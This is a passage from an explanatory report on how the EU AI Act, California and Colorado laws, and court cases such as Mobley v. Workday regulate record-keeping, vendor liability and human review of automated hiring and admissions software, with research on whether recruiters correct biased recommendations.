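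- The UK government's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025) proposed a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for auditors, and held off on accrediting audit firms because the field was too immature.
- ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), an international standard, sets requirements for firms that certify how organisations manage AI.

The Californian registration scheme is the least ambitious and would probably do the least harm. It would let employers check who had been reported for misconduct, but registration doesn't prove competence. The protection from lawsuits in Senate Bill 813 is much riskier. Certifiers would compete for developers' business, so some might relax their standards, and an applicant harmed by a certified tool could find it harder to sue. The ISO standard covers an organisation's management processes, so a firm could meet it and still use a tool with an impact ratio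 of 0.4.

Licensing could also exclude people who have done some of the most useful work. The students who searched for audit reports had no professional qualification, and academics who test products from the outside might not want to pay for a licence. A law could avoid this by requiring licences only for the audits that employers must commission. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) object instead to fixed standards, which they think would soon become outdated and could do harm. They would prefer a permanent board that keeps revising the standards.

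The EU chose self-assessment over outside audits for hiring software. From December 2027, the AI Act will require providers to check their own recruitment systems against its rules before selling them. This avoids the shortage of qualified auditors, but it relies on the provider, which has the most to lose from a bad result.

New York could fix some of the problems with its audit law without licensing auditors. DCWP wrote the rule about the median score and the example that pools employers, so it can replace both without a council vote. The law describes its list of groups as a minimum, so the department may also be able to add age. Requiring validation would probably need new legislation, and employers would have a good argument against it for jobs that few people hold, where a proper study may be impossible.

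## Which records must vendors and employers keep, and who answers for the system?

From 2 December 2027, companies will have to write a technical file on new hiring or admissions software before selling it in the European Union, and keep the file for ten years. From January 2027, Colorado will require vendors to give their customers a much shorter description, but vendors need not include whether anyone has tested the software. These records matter most when an applicant sues, because by then the vendor may have replaced the model several times.

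### What goes into the EU's technical file

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses, including software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates, influences promotions and dismissals, or determines admission to schools and universities. The provider, the act's term for a developer, can claim an exemption if the software does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. Ranking applicants by their résumés is almost certainly profiling. A program that only turned scanned transcripts into text could probably get the exemption, although the errors in Cortex show that such a program can harm applicants too. The European Commission has drafted guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

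Suppose the vendor of the call centre's résumé software wants to sell it in Germany. The act would require the vendor to:

- look for foreseeable harms throughout the product's life and reduce them
- use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and check them for bias
- write the technical file
- make the software log its activity automatically
- test its accuracy and report the results in the instructions for customers
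- design it so that a person can oversee it

Annex IV requires the vendor to explain in the file what the software optimises for, how the vendor obtained and labelled the data, and what could foreseeably go wrong. The vendor must also report accuracy for the specific groups the software will assess and include dated, signed test reports. A file on GRADE, the PhD admissions model in Texas, would have had to state that the model optimised for agreement with past admissions committees, so readers would have known to ask whether those committees had chosen well.

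The act sets no minimum accuracy for hiring tools and doesn't specify what their accuracy should be measured against. A vendor could report how often its software agrees with recruiters without ever measuring job performance. A regulator could object, because the act requires tests that suit the software's purpose, and few employers buy such software just to copy their recruiters.

### The vendor certifies itself

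A provider of hiring or admissions software normally checks its own documentation and quality controls against the act's requirements, though some biometric systems need approval from an outside body. The provider then signs a declaration that the product complies, puts the CE mark on it and registers it in an EU database. A CE mark on hiring software therefore doesn't mean that anyone outside the vendor has examined it.

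Authorities can later demand the file and, in some circumstances, the training data and source code. They can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Applicants have no right to see the file. A careless vendor may therefore face no scrutiny until somebody complains, and few applicants will know enough to do so.

### When an employer becomes the provider

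An employer can take on the vendor's duties without building anything. Under the act, a company that changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. Suppose a Berlin firm sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants. On the most natural reading of the act, the firm would have to produce the whole technical file, including an account of how the developer trained a model that the firm can't inspect.

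Many small employers will probably do this without realising it. A specialist vendor's product may cost more, but the vendor has to supply the file.

### New dates and late standards

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 with an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the law firm Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which may help employers that want to compare results by ethnicity.

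The act generally doesn't apply to systems already on the market when the rules start, unless the provider later changes their design significantly. Software for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if its design hasn't changed. A vendor that retrains its model every few months will find it hard to argue that the design hasn't changed significantly, but one with an old, stable product could sell it for years without a file.

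The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the postponement was meant to give companies access to standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect. The law presumes that a provider complies with a requirement if it follows an official European standard that covers it. The European standards bodies missed their original deadline in 2025 and released their first draft, on quality management, for public comment that October. Until a vendor has a standard to follow, it must decide for itself what "sufficiently representative" data are, without knowing whether the regulator will agree.

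### What European employers and universities owe

A deployer must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor how the software performs and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Employers and universities must also tell applicants when such a system makes or assists decisions about them. This duty is separate from the explanation that applicants can request under Article 86.

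Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must also assess the software's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment covers how and how often they will use the software, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must notify the regulator of the results. A public university would have to do this assessment, but a supermarket chain would not, even if it rejected far more people. Both will usually need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, which already applies.

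### California's risk assessments

California puts the main duty on the business that uses the software. Under the state's privacy regulations, a business that uses automated decision-making technology for a decision such as hiring must first write a risk assessment that weighs the benefits against the risks to people's privacy. The business may consider unlawful discrimination among the harms. It must review the assessment every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. For uses that began before 2026, it has until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment.

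A business sends the regulator only a summary and an executive's attestation, but must supply a full assessment within 30 days if the regulator asks. A developer that trained its system on personal information must give business customers the facts they need for their own assessments.

California's narrow definition of ADMT limits these requirements. The Sacramento recruiter who read all 40 résumés beside a ranking probably wasn't using ADMT, so her use of the ranking wouldn't require her employer to do a risk assessment, although another activity could, such as selling personal information.

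### Colorado's lighter duties

The Colorado General Assembly's 2026 act requires a developer to give each deployer a general statement of the software's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of training data as far as it knows them, and the software's known limitations. The developer must also provide instructions for monitoring and human review, and the information the employer needs for its letters to rejected applicants. If an update is likely to affect the software's results, the developer must notify customers within a reasonable time. It can do so through public release notes if it alerts each customer to them.

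The call centre's vendor could comply with a statement like this: "For ranking applicants for customer-service jobs. Do not use for promotions. Trained on résumés, job descriptions and past hiring decisions. Less reliable for résumés not written in English." The call centre would not learn from it whether high scorers handle calls well. The act also covers only *known* limitations, so a vendor that has never compared its results for men and women may have less to disclose than one that tests carefully.

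The act does not require developers to disclose their testing, its methods or its results. Ogletree Deakins reports that the Attorney General asked for comments on whether they should have to, while his department was preparing the rules. The firm thought stronger disclosure could help employers choose tools.

Deployers must keep records for three years from the date of the decision, and developers for three years from the date they created the record. If the vendor wrote its description in January 2027 and never changed it, it might discard its records on that description in January 2030. An applicant whom the call centre rejected in December 2029 could still be preparing a lawsuit then. Employers should therefore save their own copies of everything the vendor sends.

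The act's definition of a developer excludes a person who builds a system for internal purposes and doesn't make it available to others. A company that builds software only for its own use therefore has no developer duties, though it still has a deployer's duties. The compliance vendor GLACIS nevertheless gives a health-care system that builds its own AI as an example of an organisation with both sets of duties.

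| | EU AI Act | California privacy rules | Colorado act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does most of the writing | The vendor | The business using the software | The vendor |
| Accuracy | The vendor must test and report it | No specific test | Known limitations only |
| Who can ask for the records | Regulators | Regulators | Customers get the description; the Attorney General enforces |
| How long to keep them | Ten years for the file, at least six months for logs | Five years, or as long as the processing continues if longer | Three years |
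| Start | 2 December 2027 | 2026, or the end of 2027 for existing uses | 1 January 2027 |

California's employment regulations require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. The EU's retention period for logs is only six months, so the record of an applicant's score could be gone if she complains in the seventh month.

### What Colorado gave up

Colorado's 2024 act, which the General Assembly later amended and then repealed, would have required most deployers to assess each high-risk system every year. They would have had to describe its purpose, data, performance and limitations, and analyse whether it risked discriminating. Developers would have had to supply, where feasible, the documentation that deployers needed for these assessments.

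The main loss is that most Colorado employers no longer have to ask whether their software works. Rejected applicants wouldn't have seen the assessments, which would have gone to the Attorney General on request. But employers filling in the required section on performance would have had to ask their vendors for figures, and vendors with none might have lost sales.

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the change more favourably, as a shift in focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. This is true for individuals, because the new duties begin mostly when somebody loses an opportunity, but less true for groups, since the act doesn't require anyone to count outcomes by group.

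A better argument for dropping the assessments is that they could have helped protect employers whose software discriminated. The 2024 act presumed that a firm had used reasonable care if it complied with the act's requirements, so an employer with complete paperwork would have had some defense. The new act gives no such protection. Small employers also avoid an annual report that many would have copied from the vendor.

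Lawmakers could have kept the assessments and dropped the presumption, which would have given employers a reason to look for problems without rewarding them for the paperwork.

### Datasheets, model cards and assurance cases

Researchers had worked out formats for most of these records before lawmakers required them. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, borrowing the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its properties. A datasheet records the reason for collecting the data, the people they describe, the steps taken to label and clean them, and the uses to avoid. Annex IV of the AI Act uses the term "datasheets".

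A year later, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which describe a trained model in a page or two. The most useful part is a breakdown of the model's performance by group, including combined groups such as older women. Model cards are now common, but a 2024 study of about 32,000 cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face found that the sections on limitations and evaluation were often empty, while those on training were the most often complete.

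An assurance case is an argument as well as a record. Engineers use similar documents for railways, nuclear plants and oil platforms. The firm states a claim, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. For the call centre, the main claim might be that the ranking picks out people who will handle calls well. One smaller claim would be that high scorers resolve more calls than low scorers, perhaps supported by a study of 400 recent hires. Another would be that next year's applicants will resemble those 400. If the firm has no evidence for that claim, a reader can easily see the gap.

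A firm that argues its own system is sound may start from the conclusion it wants. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the document as paperwork. A vendor writing about its own product has the same temptation, so someone who would benefit from finding a flaw should read the vendor's case.

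ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI. An outside certifier can confirm that a vendor has policies, assigns responsibilities and reviews its risks. The certificate doesn't show that any particular product predicts job performance. Colorado's 2024 act would have let firms use compliance with this standard as part of a legal defence, but the 2026 act has no such provision.

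### A file for a résumé-ranking tool

The call centre and its vendor could combine these formats in one file. The last column shows whether each item is evidence that the tool is regular (it follows its rule), valid (it measures what it is supposed to measure) or lawful.

| Item | Who has it | What it records | Helps to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use and limits | Vendor | The jobs the tool suits, and uses to avoid | Valid, lawful |
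| Job analysis | Employer | What call-centre staff actually do | Valid, lawful |
| Datasheet | Vendor | Whose résumés trained the model, and what counted as success | Valid, lawful |
| Model card | Vendor | Test results overall and by group | Valid, lawful |
| Version log | Vendor | Each release, with a hash and the date it went live | Regular |
| Settings log | Employer | Cut-offs, weights and prompts, and who changed them | Regular |
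| Application log | Both | The text the software extracted, the score, the version and the time | Regular |
| Validation study | Employer | How scores compare with later performance | Valid, lawful |
| Pass rates for each job | Employer | Results by sex, race and age | Lawful |
| Alternatives | Both | Other models they tried, their accuracy and their disparities | Lawful |
| Letters and complaints | Employer | What it told applicants, and the errors they reported | Regular, lawful |

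Employers can easily forget to keep the text that software extracts from a résumé. The Denver applicant lost her chance because software read her eight years of experience as eight months. If the employer had kept only her résumé and her score of 43, its staff would have had no record showing why a good résumé scored low.

The items on validity are the hardest to produce, and no vendor can supply all of them because it doesn't know how the call centre's staff perform. The call centre can't produce them all either, since it can't see the training data. An employer too small to run a validation study could still ask the vendor for a study of similar jobs, keep the vendor's documents, and write down why it chose its cut-off, which would take an afternoon.

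Keeping more records also creates risks for applicants. The employer should store data on race and age where recruiters can't see them, and delete the whole file once the legal retention periods and any disputes have ended.

### What the UK regulator found

Real vendors often have much less than this. In November 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, published the results of its audits of companies that supply AI tools for finding, screening and selecting candidates. It made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part.

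Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed people's sex and ethnicity from details such as their names, often so the vendor could test for bias. The regulator considered such guesses too unreliable for that purpose. If the software classifies a woman's name as male, the bias test counts her as a man, which could hide the disparity it was supposed to find.

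Some vendors collected far more information than they needed and kept it indefinitely, building large databases of people without their knowledge. Some had tested their tools only enough to show that they were more accurate than chance, which the regulator thought insufficient. Several had wrongly described themselves as processors, meaning firms that only follow their customers' instructions, and so hadn't accepted responsibilities that were legally theirs.

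Because the companies had agreed to the audits, vendors with more to hide probably did not take part. The regulator was checking compliance with data protection law, so even a company that adopted every recommendation might never have tested whether its scores predict job performance.

### Mobley v. Workday

An American case is testing whether applicants can hold a vendor directly responsible. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, has applied since 2017 for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening features. He says he was rejected every time, according to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

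| Date | What the judge decided |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Applicants can sue Workday as its customers' "agent", but not as an employment agency |
| May 2025 | The age claim can go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over |
| March 2026 | Applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age law |
| May 2026 | Workday can withhold its bias tests, but must hand over reports on its own workforce |
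| June 2026 | The claims under California law can go ahead |
| July 2026 | Workday can't appeal the age ruling immediately |

Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains the 2024 ruling in *Mobley v. Workday*. Judge Rita Lin found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. She found no support for calling Workday an employment agency, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that it recruited people. The EEOC had supported Mobley, citing guidance that it later deleted, as Bloomberg Government reported.

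The 2025 decision depended on treating Workday's use of its recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants as a "unified policy". A vendor that wants to dispute that it has such a policy must show that its customers used the software in very different ways. A log of each customer's settings, if the vendor kept one, could show this.

Employment lawyer Heather Bussing concluded in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the March 2026 order had changed little, though other commentators made a lot of it. The question it answered, whether the relevant part of the age discrimination act protects job applicants, could still decide the case. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that this part protects only employees. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page records that in July Lin refused to let Workday take the issue to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court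 for California, mid-case. Workday can raise it again at the end, so the applicants could win at trial and then lose on this point.

In June 2026, Judge Lin held that Workday could be directly liable under California's employment law for what it does on employers' behalf. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that this liability doesn't depend on whether the employer is liable. Applicants in other states can also use the law, because they allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Lin also allowed a claim that the software treats signs such as medical leave as a proxy for disability. She struck out the plaintiffs' theory that Workday was liable as an employer for screening its own staff, because they had added it without permission.

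### The bias tests that nobody can see

The May 2026 ruling on evidence may affect more vendors than any of the others. The plaintiffs asked for the data from Workday's bias tests, but Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused because attorney-client privilege protects confidential legal advice and the material behind it. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, lists her reasons: Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the tests were for legal advice and not for business, and the company hadn't given the data to a regulator.

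Workday told the public in an "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias. Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit didn't waive the privilege. A vendor can therefore advertise its testing to customers and keep the results from the people suing it.

Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run their bias tests under lawyers' direction for this reason. That protects a company with bad results but limits how a company can use good ones. If Workday argued at trial that its tests had found no disparity, it would probably have to reveal them. A vendor also couldn't easily keep tests privileged while including them in an EU technical file, which regulators can demand, or publishing them as a New York audit. A vendor that wants to use test results as evidence therefore needs at least one test it is prepared to disclose.

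The plaintiffs also wanted data on the people who had applied through Workday. Beeler found that they hadn't shown that Workday controlled its customers' data. Workday's contracts allow it to hand over the data under a court order, but don't entitle it to obtain the data on demand. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the data. Beeler encouraged the parties to work it out. An applicant with less determined lawyers might well have given up at that point.

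The judge did order Workday to produce the workforce reports it had filed with the federal government, because the company uses its own hiring tools and the reports could show what it knew about disparities. Future plaintiffs may not have such reports, since the EEOC has voted to stop collecting them each year.

Age claims also have a separate defence, which lets an employer accused of an unintentional disparity win by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. This is easier to prove than business necessity, but the vendor of a scoring model first has to find out which factors the model uses. A datasheet and a record of the model's main features would help.

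### Who pays in Colorado

Colorado's act settles some questions that Lin has had to work out from older law. A developer or a deployer can be liable under the state's discrimination laws, and the court decides each one's share of the fault. The order blocking the Attorney General shouldn't stop these lawsuits, since applicants can bring them without him.

Suppose an applicant wins $400,000 from the call centre and its vendor. The court finds the vendor 60 percent at fault, because it trained the model on biased decisions, and the call centre 40 percent, because it ignored complaints. The vendor owes $240,000 and the call centre $160,000. Under the act, neither has to pay the other's share unless existing law already requires it. If the vendor has gone bankrupt, the applicant may get only $160,000.

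A developer is liable only if the employer used the software in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If the call centre used the résumé ranking to choose supervisors, and the vendor had offered it only for hiring agents, the call centre alone would be liable. But a vendor that advertised its software as suitable for any role would struggle to use this defence, whatever its documentation said. Employers should save the advertisements and sales emails along with the manual.

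The act also voids contract terms that make one party cover liability for the other party's discrimination. Without this rule, a large vendor could use its standard terms to shift its share of the liability to customers. There is an exception for a developer that supplied the required documentation and whose customer used the software in an unintended way, which gives vendors a financial reason to write the documents. Both parties can still buy insurance.

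Dividing the fault will be difficult in practice. The call centre would have to show that the model was already biased when it arrived, and the evidence would be in the vendor's test results. If a Colorado court followed Beeler's reasoning, the vendor could withhold tests that its lawyers had directed. An employer can no longer make the vendor promise to pay for everything, so it should ask, before signing the contract, for the right to see those results.

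## Does human review make an automated process sound?

An employer that can't see its vendor's test results can still say that a recruiter makes the final decision, and it has good reason to, because several laws apply only when software does most of the deciding. But in experiments people often follow biased recommendations, and even a careful recruiter can't tell from one application whether the scores predict anything.

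### Before and after a decision

Human involvement can put a system outside a rule's scope. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions, and California's ADMT rules cover only software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. New York City requires no audit if the software's score counts for no more than the other criteria.

Human review can also be a remedy after a rejection, and Colorado provides a right to it. The reviewer then gets one file and usually the applicant's account of what went wrong, while a recruiter in the first round may get 2,400 files and a ranking.

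Courts sometimes check whether the human reviewer had a real part in the decision. The SCHUFA judgment depended on how strongly lenders relied on the score, even though the bank formally refused the loan. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court held that Uber hadn't shown this review was much more than symbolic, partly because the company hadn't explained the reviewers' qualifications.

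### California's test and Colorado's presumption

California and Colorado both ask how much a person contributed, but they start from opposite assumptions.

| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| When the rules apply | The business uses the output without human involvement | The output materially influences the decision, which the rules presume if the employer looked at a score before or while deciding |
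| What the person must do | Know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | Review substantial information other than the output, with enough time, expertise and authority |
| A manager who reads the score and the whole file | Probably outside the rules | Inside the rules unless the employer has evidence of the review |

Staney quotes a hiring example from the adopted text of the Colorado rules. A hiring manager reviews each candidate's work samples, interviews them all, and looks at their AI scores. The rules still presume that the scores materially influenced the decision, because the manager saw them while making it. The employer can probably rebut this presumption "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything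 else, the employer cannot rebut it.

An employer can also point to decisions that went against the software as useful evidence that its reviewers use their own judgment, but an accurate tool leaves few such decisions. Suppose a recruiter reads 40 résumés carefully and agrees with the software on 37. She has three disagreements to show, while a colleague who copied the software has none. If the software had been right every time, she would have had none either.

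The U.S. Chamber of Commerce raised this problem in October, when the draft applied the presumption if the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the result was "consistent with" it. Crenshaw objected that this confused correlation with causation, penalised accurate tools and gave employers less reason to have people review anything. The Chamber also pointed out that the act requires the output to affect the outcome, and agreement between the two doesn't prove that it did.

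The adopted wording that Staney quotes doesn't mention agreement as a condition. That answers part of the objection, but it also seems to extend the presumption to decisions that contradicted the score. I still think the presumption is reasonable, because only the employer knows how its recruiter decided, and a rejected applicant could never prove that the score influenced the recruiter.

The department proposed two versions in August. According to Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, they differed mainly in how hard the presumption would be to rebut, and the second would make it easier to keep a tool outside the act. The department chose the second. The Chamber supported that choice but also wanted to exclude software that only applies a cut-off set by people, such as rejecting anyone without a nursing licence.

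The Chamber has a point, since a program that checks for a licence doesn't exercise judgement. But the program may misread the licence, as software misread the Denver applicant's eight years of experience. She needed a disclosure as much as someone whom a complicated model had scored badly.

### What a review on request involves

The Colorado General Assembly defined "meaningful human review" in the act. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, be trained, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and not default to the software's output. The reviewer must also understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data behind it, and the main factors that produced it. The vendor can still keep its code and model weights secret.

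Staney reports that under the adopted rules AI "may not assist" in the review. The August draft barred "ADMT", and the act's definition of that term excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, translate or organise information for human review. Under that definition, a reviewer might be allowed to translate a foreign reference with software, but not to ask a chatbot whether the applicant deserves an interview. The safer course for an employer is to use neither tool in the review.

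The Colorado Department of Law's August draft set more detailed requirements for the review, though the department may have changed some of them before adoption. Whenever feasible, the reviewer would be someone who had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had. Senior managers could not steer the reviewer, and the employer would have to protect the reviewer from retaliation.

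What the reviewer does would depend on what went wrong:

- If the software malfunctioned, the employer could correct it and run the decision again. This would suit the Denver applicant.
- If the software lacked important information or used the wrong factors, the reviewer would probably have to weigh new evidence from the applicant. This would suit someone who had managed staff in a family business that the software didn't recognise as relevant experience.

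In one of the draft's examples, a shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card, and the reviewer checks only that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. An employer might do the same with the bookkeeper who scored 52 when the cut-off was 60, confirming only that the arithmetic was right and that 52 is less than 60. That would check whether the system is regular, but the bookkeeper would learn nothing about whether the cut-off made sense.

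An employer may refuse a review that isn't commercially reasonable. Under the draft, it would have to prove this with specific evidence. The assessment would weigh factors such as the harm to the applicant, the cost and the employer's size. The draft presumed that a review was reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing. A single rejected job application probably wouldn't trigger that presumption, but a large employer would still struggle to argue that it can't afford to have someone read one résumé.

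### Do people correct biased recommendations?

The most direct evidence comes from *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a University of Washington study by Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues. In the study, 528 people chose candidates for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to computer systems analyst. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. The researchers indicated race through names and affinity groups, such as an Asian student union.

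Participants worked through 1,526 screening scenarios, some without help and others with simulated AI recommendations.

| Recommendations | What participants did |
|---|---|
| None | Chose candidates of different races at equal rates |
| No racial preference | Chose candidates of different races at equal rates |
| Moderate preference, similar to bias measured in real models | Leaned the same way as the AI, whichever group it favoured |
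| Severe preference | Favoured the AI's preferred group up to about 90 percent of the time |

In some conditions, the recommendations influenced even participants who thought they were poor or unimportant. This supports Colorado's presumption, because a recruiter can sincerely but wrongly say she ignored the score.

The effect was smaller when participants took an implicit association test before screening. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Taking it made them up to 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit common stereotypes about race and status, a modest improvement compared with the influence of the recommendations.

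The experiment probably overstates how much a professional recruiter would follow a bad recommendation. The participants were not choosing their own future colleagues. The candidates were also equally qualified, so participants who didn't know the AI was biased could sensibly use it to break a tie.

Human review is a weak protection against bias because a recruiter sees only a few cases at a time, and bias is a pattern across many. Suppose software prefers the white candidate in 60 percent of evenly matched pairs, and a recruiter reviews 20 such pairs. On average, she will see it prefer the white candidate 12 times. Unbiased software would prefer the white candidate at least 12 times in about a quarter of such reviews, so she would have little reason to suspect bias. The employer could easily find the bias by combining the results of all its recruiters.

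People may also review less carefully when the software is good. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each with AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, were more likely to accept the AI's choice, and were less accurate than those with the worse one. An employer that buys a better tool should therefore expect its staff to catch fewer of the remaining mistakes.

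By contrast, the admissions officers whom Lee and colleagues studied were little affected by which of two predictions they saw. This may be because they were experienced, read the rest of the file anyway, and got a decile from the software rather than the name of a candidate to choose. Human review seems to work best when reviewers do the same reading they would have done without the software, but most employers buy software to avoid that reading. Positions in the pymetrics records averaged 2,404 applications, which would take one person three full working weeks to read at three minutes each.

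### Evidence the model never saw

Defenders of human review argue, with good reason, that only a person can weigh evidence the model never had. A candidate may explain in an interview that a two-year gap in her work history came from cancer treatment. People with gaps may leave sooner on average, as the software predicts, but that prediction could still be wrong for her.

Human reviewers have evidence that an automated process lacks, but they don't always use it well. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers could overrule the test and had information that it lacked. But among managers with similar applicants, those who appeared to overrule it more often made worse hires, who left their jobs sooner. Li's later study of résumé screening also found no sign that recruiters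 could spot talent that the data didn't show.

People are also worse than formulas at combining the same information. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), by Nathan Kuncel and colleagues, reviewed studies in which experts and simple formulas used the same scores to predict performance. The formulas' predictions correlated 0.44 with job performance, and the experts' correlated 0.28.

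The case for human review is much stronger when applicants request it. The managers Hoffman and colleagues studied chose when to overrule the test, perhaps because they liked a candidate. An applicant who asks for a review usually brings a specific claim that the reviewer can check, such as a wrong date, an illness or a qualification the software didn't recognise. I expect an hour on one of these cases to correct more mistakes than an hour glancing at a ranked list.

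Reviews on request cover only the people who ask, so the employer can't use the number of reversals as an error rate. If it reverses 8 of 100 reviewed decisions, it still knows little about errors among the thousands of applicants who didn't ask. It can learn from the causes of the reversals, though. If five of the eight involved misread dates, it should fix the software and recheck the dates in everyone else's applications.

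### When reviewers make a process less regular

Programs give the same answer to the same application, except that language models can vary, but two recruiters may disagree. Suppose two applicants both score 58 when the cut-off is 60. One recruiter likes unusual careers and lets her applicant through, while the other never makes exceptions, so who gets an interview depends on which recruiter reviewed each application.

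Recruiters' exceptions can also create a disparity that the software didn't have. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the software passes 300 of each. If recruiters then reinstate 100 of the rejected men and 10 of the rejected women, 400 men and 310 women advance.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the software | 300 | 300 | 1.00 |
| Passed after exceptions | 400 | 310 | 0.78 |

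A New York audit of the software's results would show a ratio of 1.00. The employer should write down in advance what justifies an exception, and recalculate pass rates after the recruiters finish.

Careful review can't establish validity either. If recruiters agree with the software 95 percent of the time, both may simply favour the same kind of résumé, as with the PhD admissions model in Texas. Their agreement is even weaker evidence if they saw its score first.

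### California's law on dismissals

California has gone further for workers than for applicants. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, as WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in October 2025 because he considered it too broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). The state's labour federation sponsored the new bill, and the business group CalChamber led the opposition.

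The enacted text of California's *SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) wrote in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other US state had such a ban. If the employer relies *primarily* on the system, a person must corroborate the result, for example with work samples, personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the result or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it.

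The employee must get a written notice with the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on a system and that a person corroborated the result, and it must name a contact for questions. The employee can also ask for a description of their data that the system used.

The corroboration rule can fail because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the result. Suppose a warehouse dismisses a packer because its system recorded only 60 items an hour. If the scanner missed a quarter of her items, a reviewer who checks its records will get the same wrong count, but one who watches her work for an hour would probably notice the error.

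Once someone shows that an employer used a system for a decision, the law requires the employer to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The clause is carelessly drafted. It begins with "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions and mentions termination only at the end, so an employer could argue that the burden of proof doesn't shift for dismissals, though a judge would probably reject that argument.

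Enforcement may be the bigger problem. The penalty is $500 per violation, so 40 unlawful dismissals could cost $20,000, although a court can add punitive damages and legal fees. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that legislators removed workers' right to sue for damages during drafting, and that workers would get a description of their last 12 months of data instead of a copy. The law also allows a union contract to waive its protections if the contract protects workers from algorithmic management in other ways.

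Senate Bill 947's rules on human review do not cover hiring. A California employer that dismisses a worker based on an automated score will need a person to corroborate the score, but it can reject 2,000 job applicants without anyone reading their résumés. Under the privacy rules, it may have to notify applicants and, unless the hiring exception applies, let them opt out or appeal.

### Records of a real review

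Colorado's August draft listed what an employer would have to keep after a review on request:

- who the reviewer was, with their authority and training
- when the review took place
- the evidence available, including anything the applicant sent
- what the reviewer knew about the software's purpose, limitations and inputs
- whether they approved, changed or overrode the result, and why

Thornhill's comment to the regulator, published by Contestability, also asked for records of what reviewers had considered. That is harder to document than what was available to them, since a reviewer can have a 12-page file and open only the first page.

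Few employers have anything like this for ordinary hiring decisions. Staney writes that in 20 years in recruitment he can't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they had decided, and that companies tracked only how fast recruiters worked.

The cheapest improvement would be to hide the score until the recruiter has entered a provisional judgement and a one-line reason. The employer could then see how often recruiters changed their minds after seeing the score, and in which direction. These records would also be good evidence for rebutting Colorado's presumption. A log of the time spent on each file is useful too, but if recruiters spend only nine seconds on each résumé, the applicants' lawyers could use the log against the employer.

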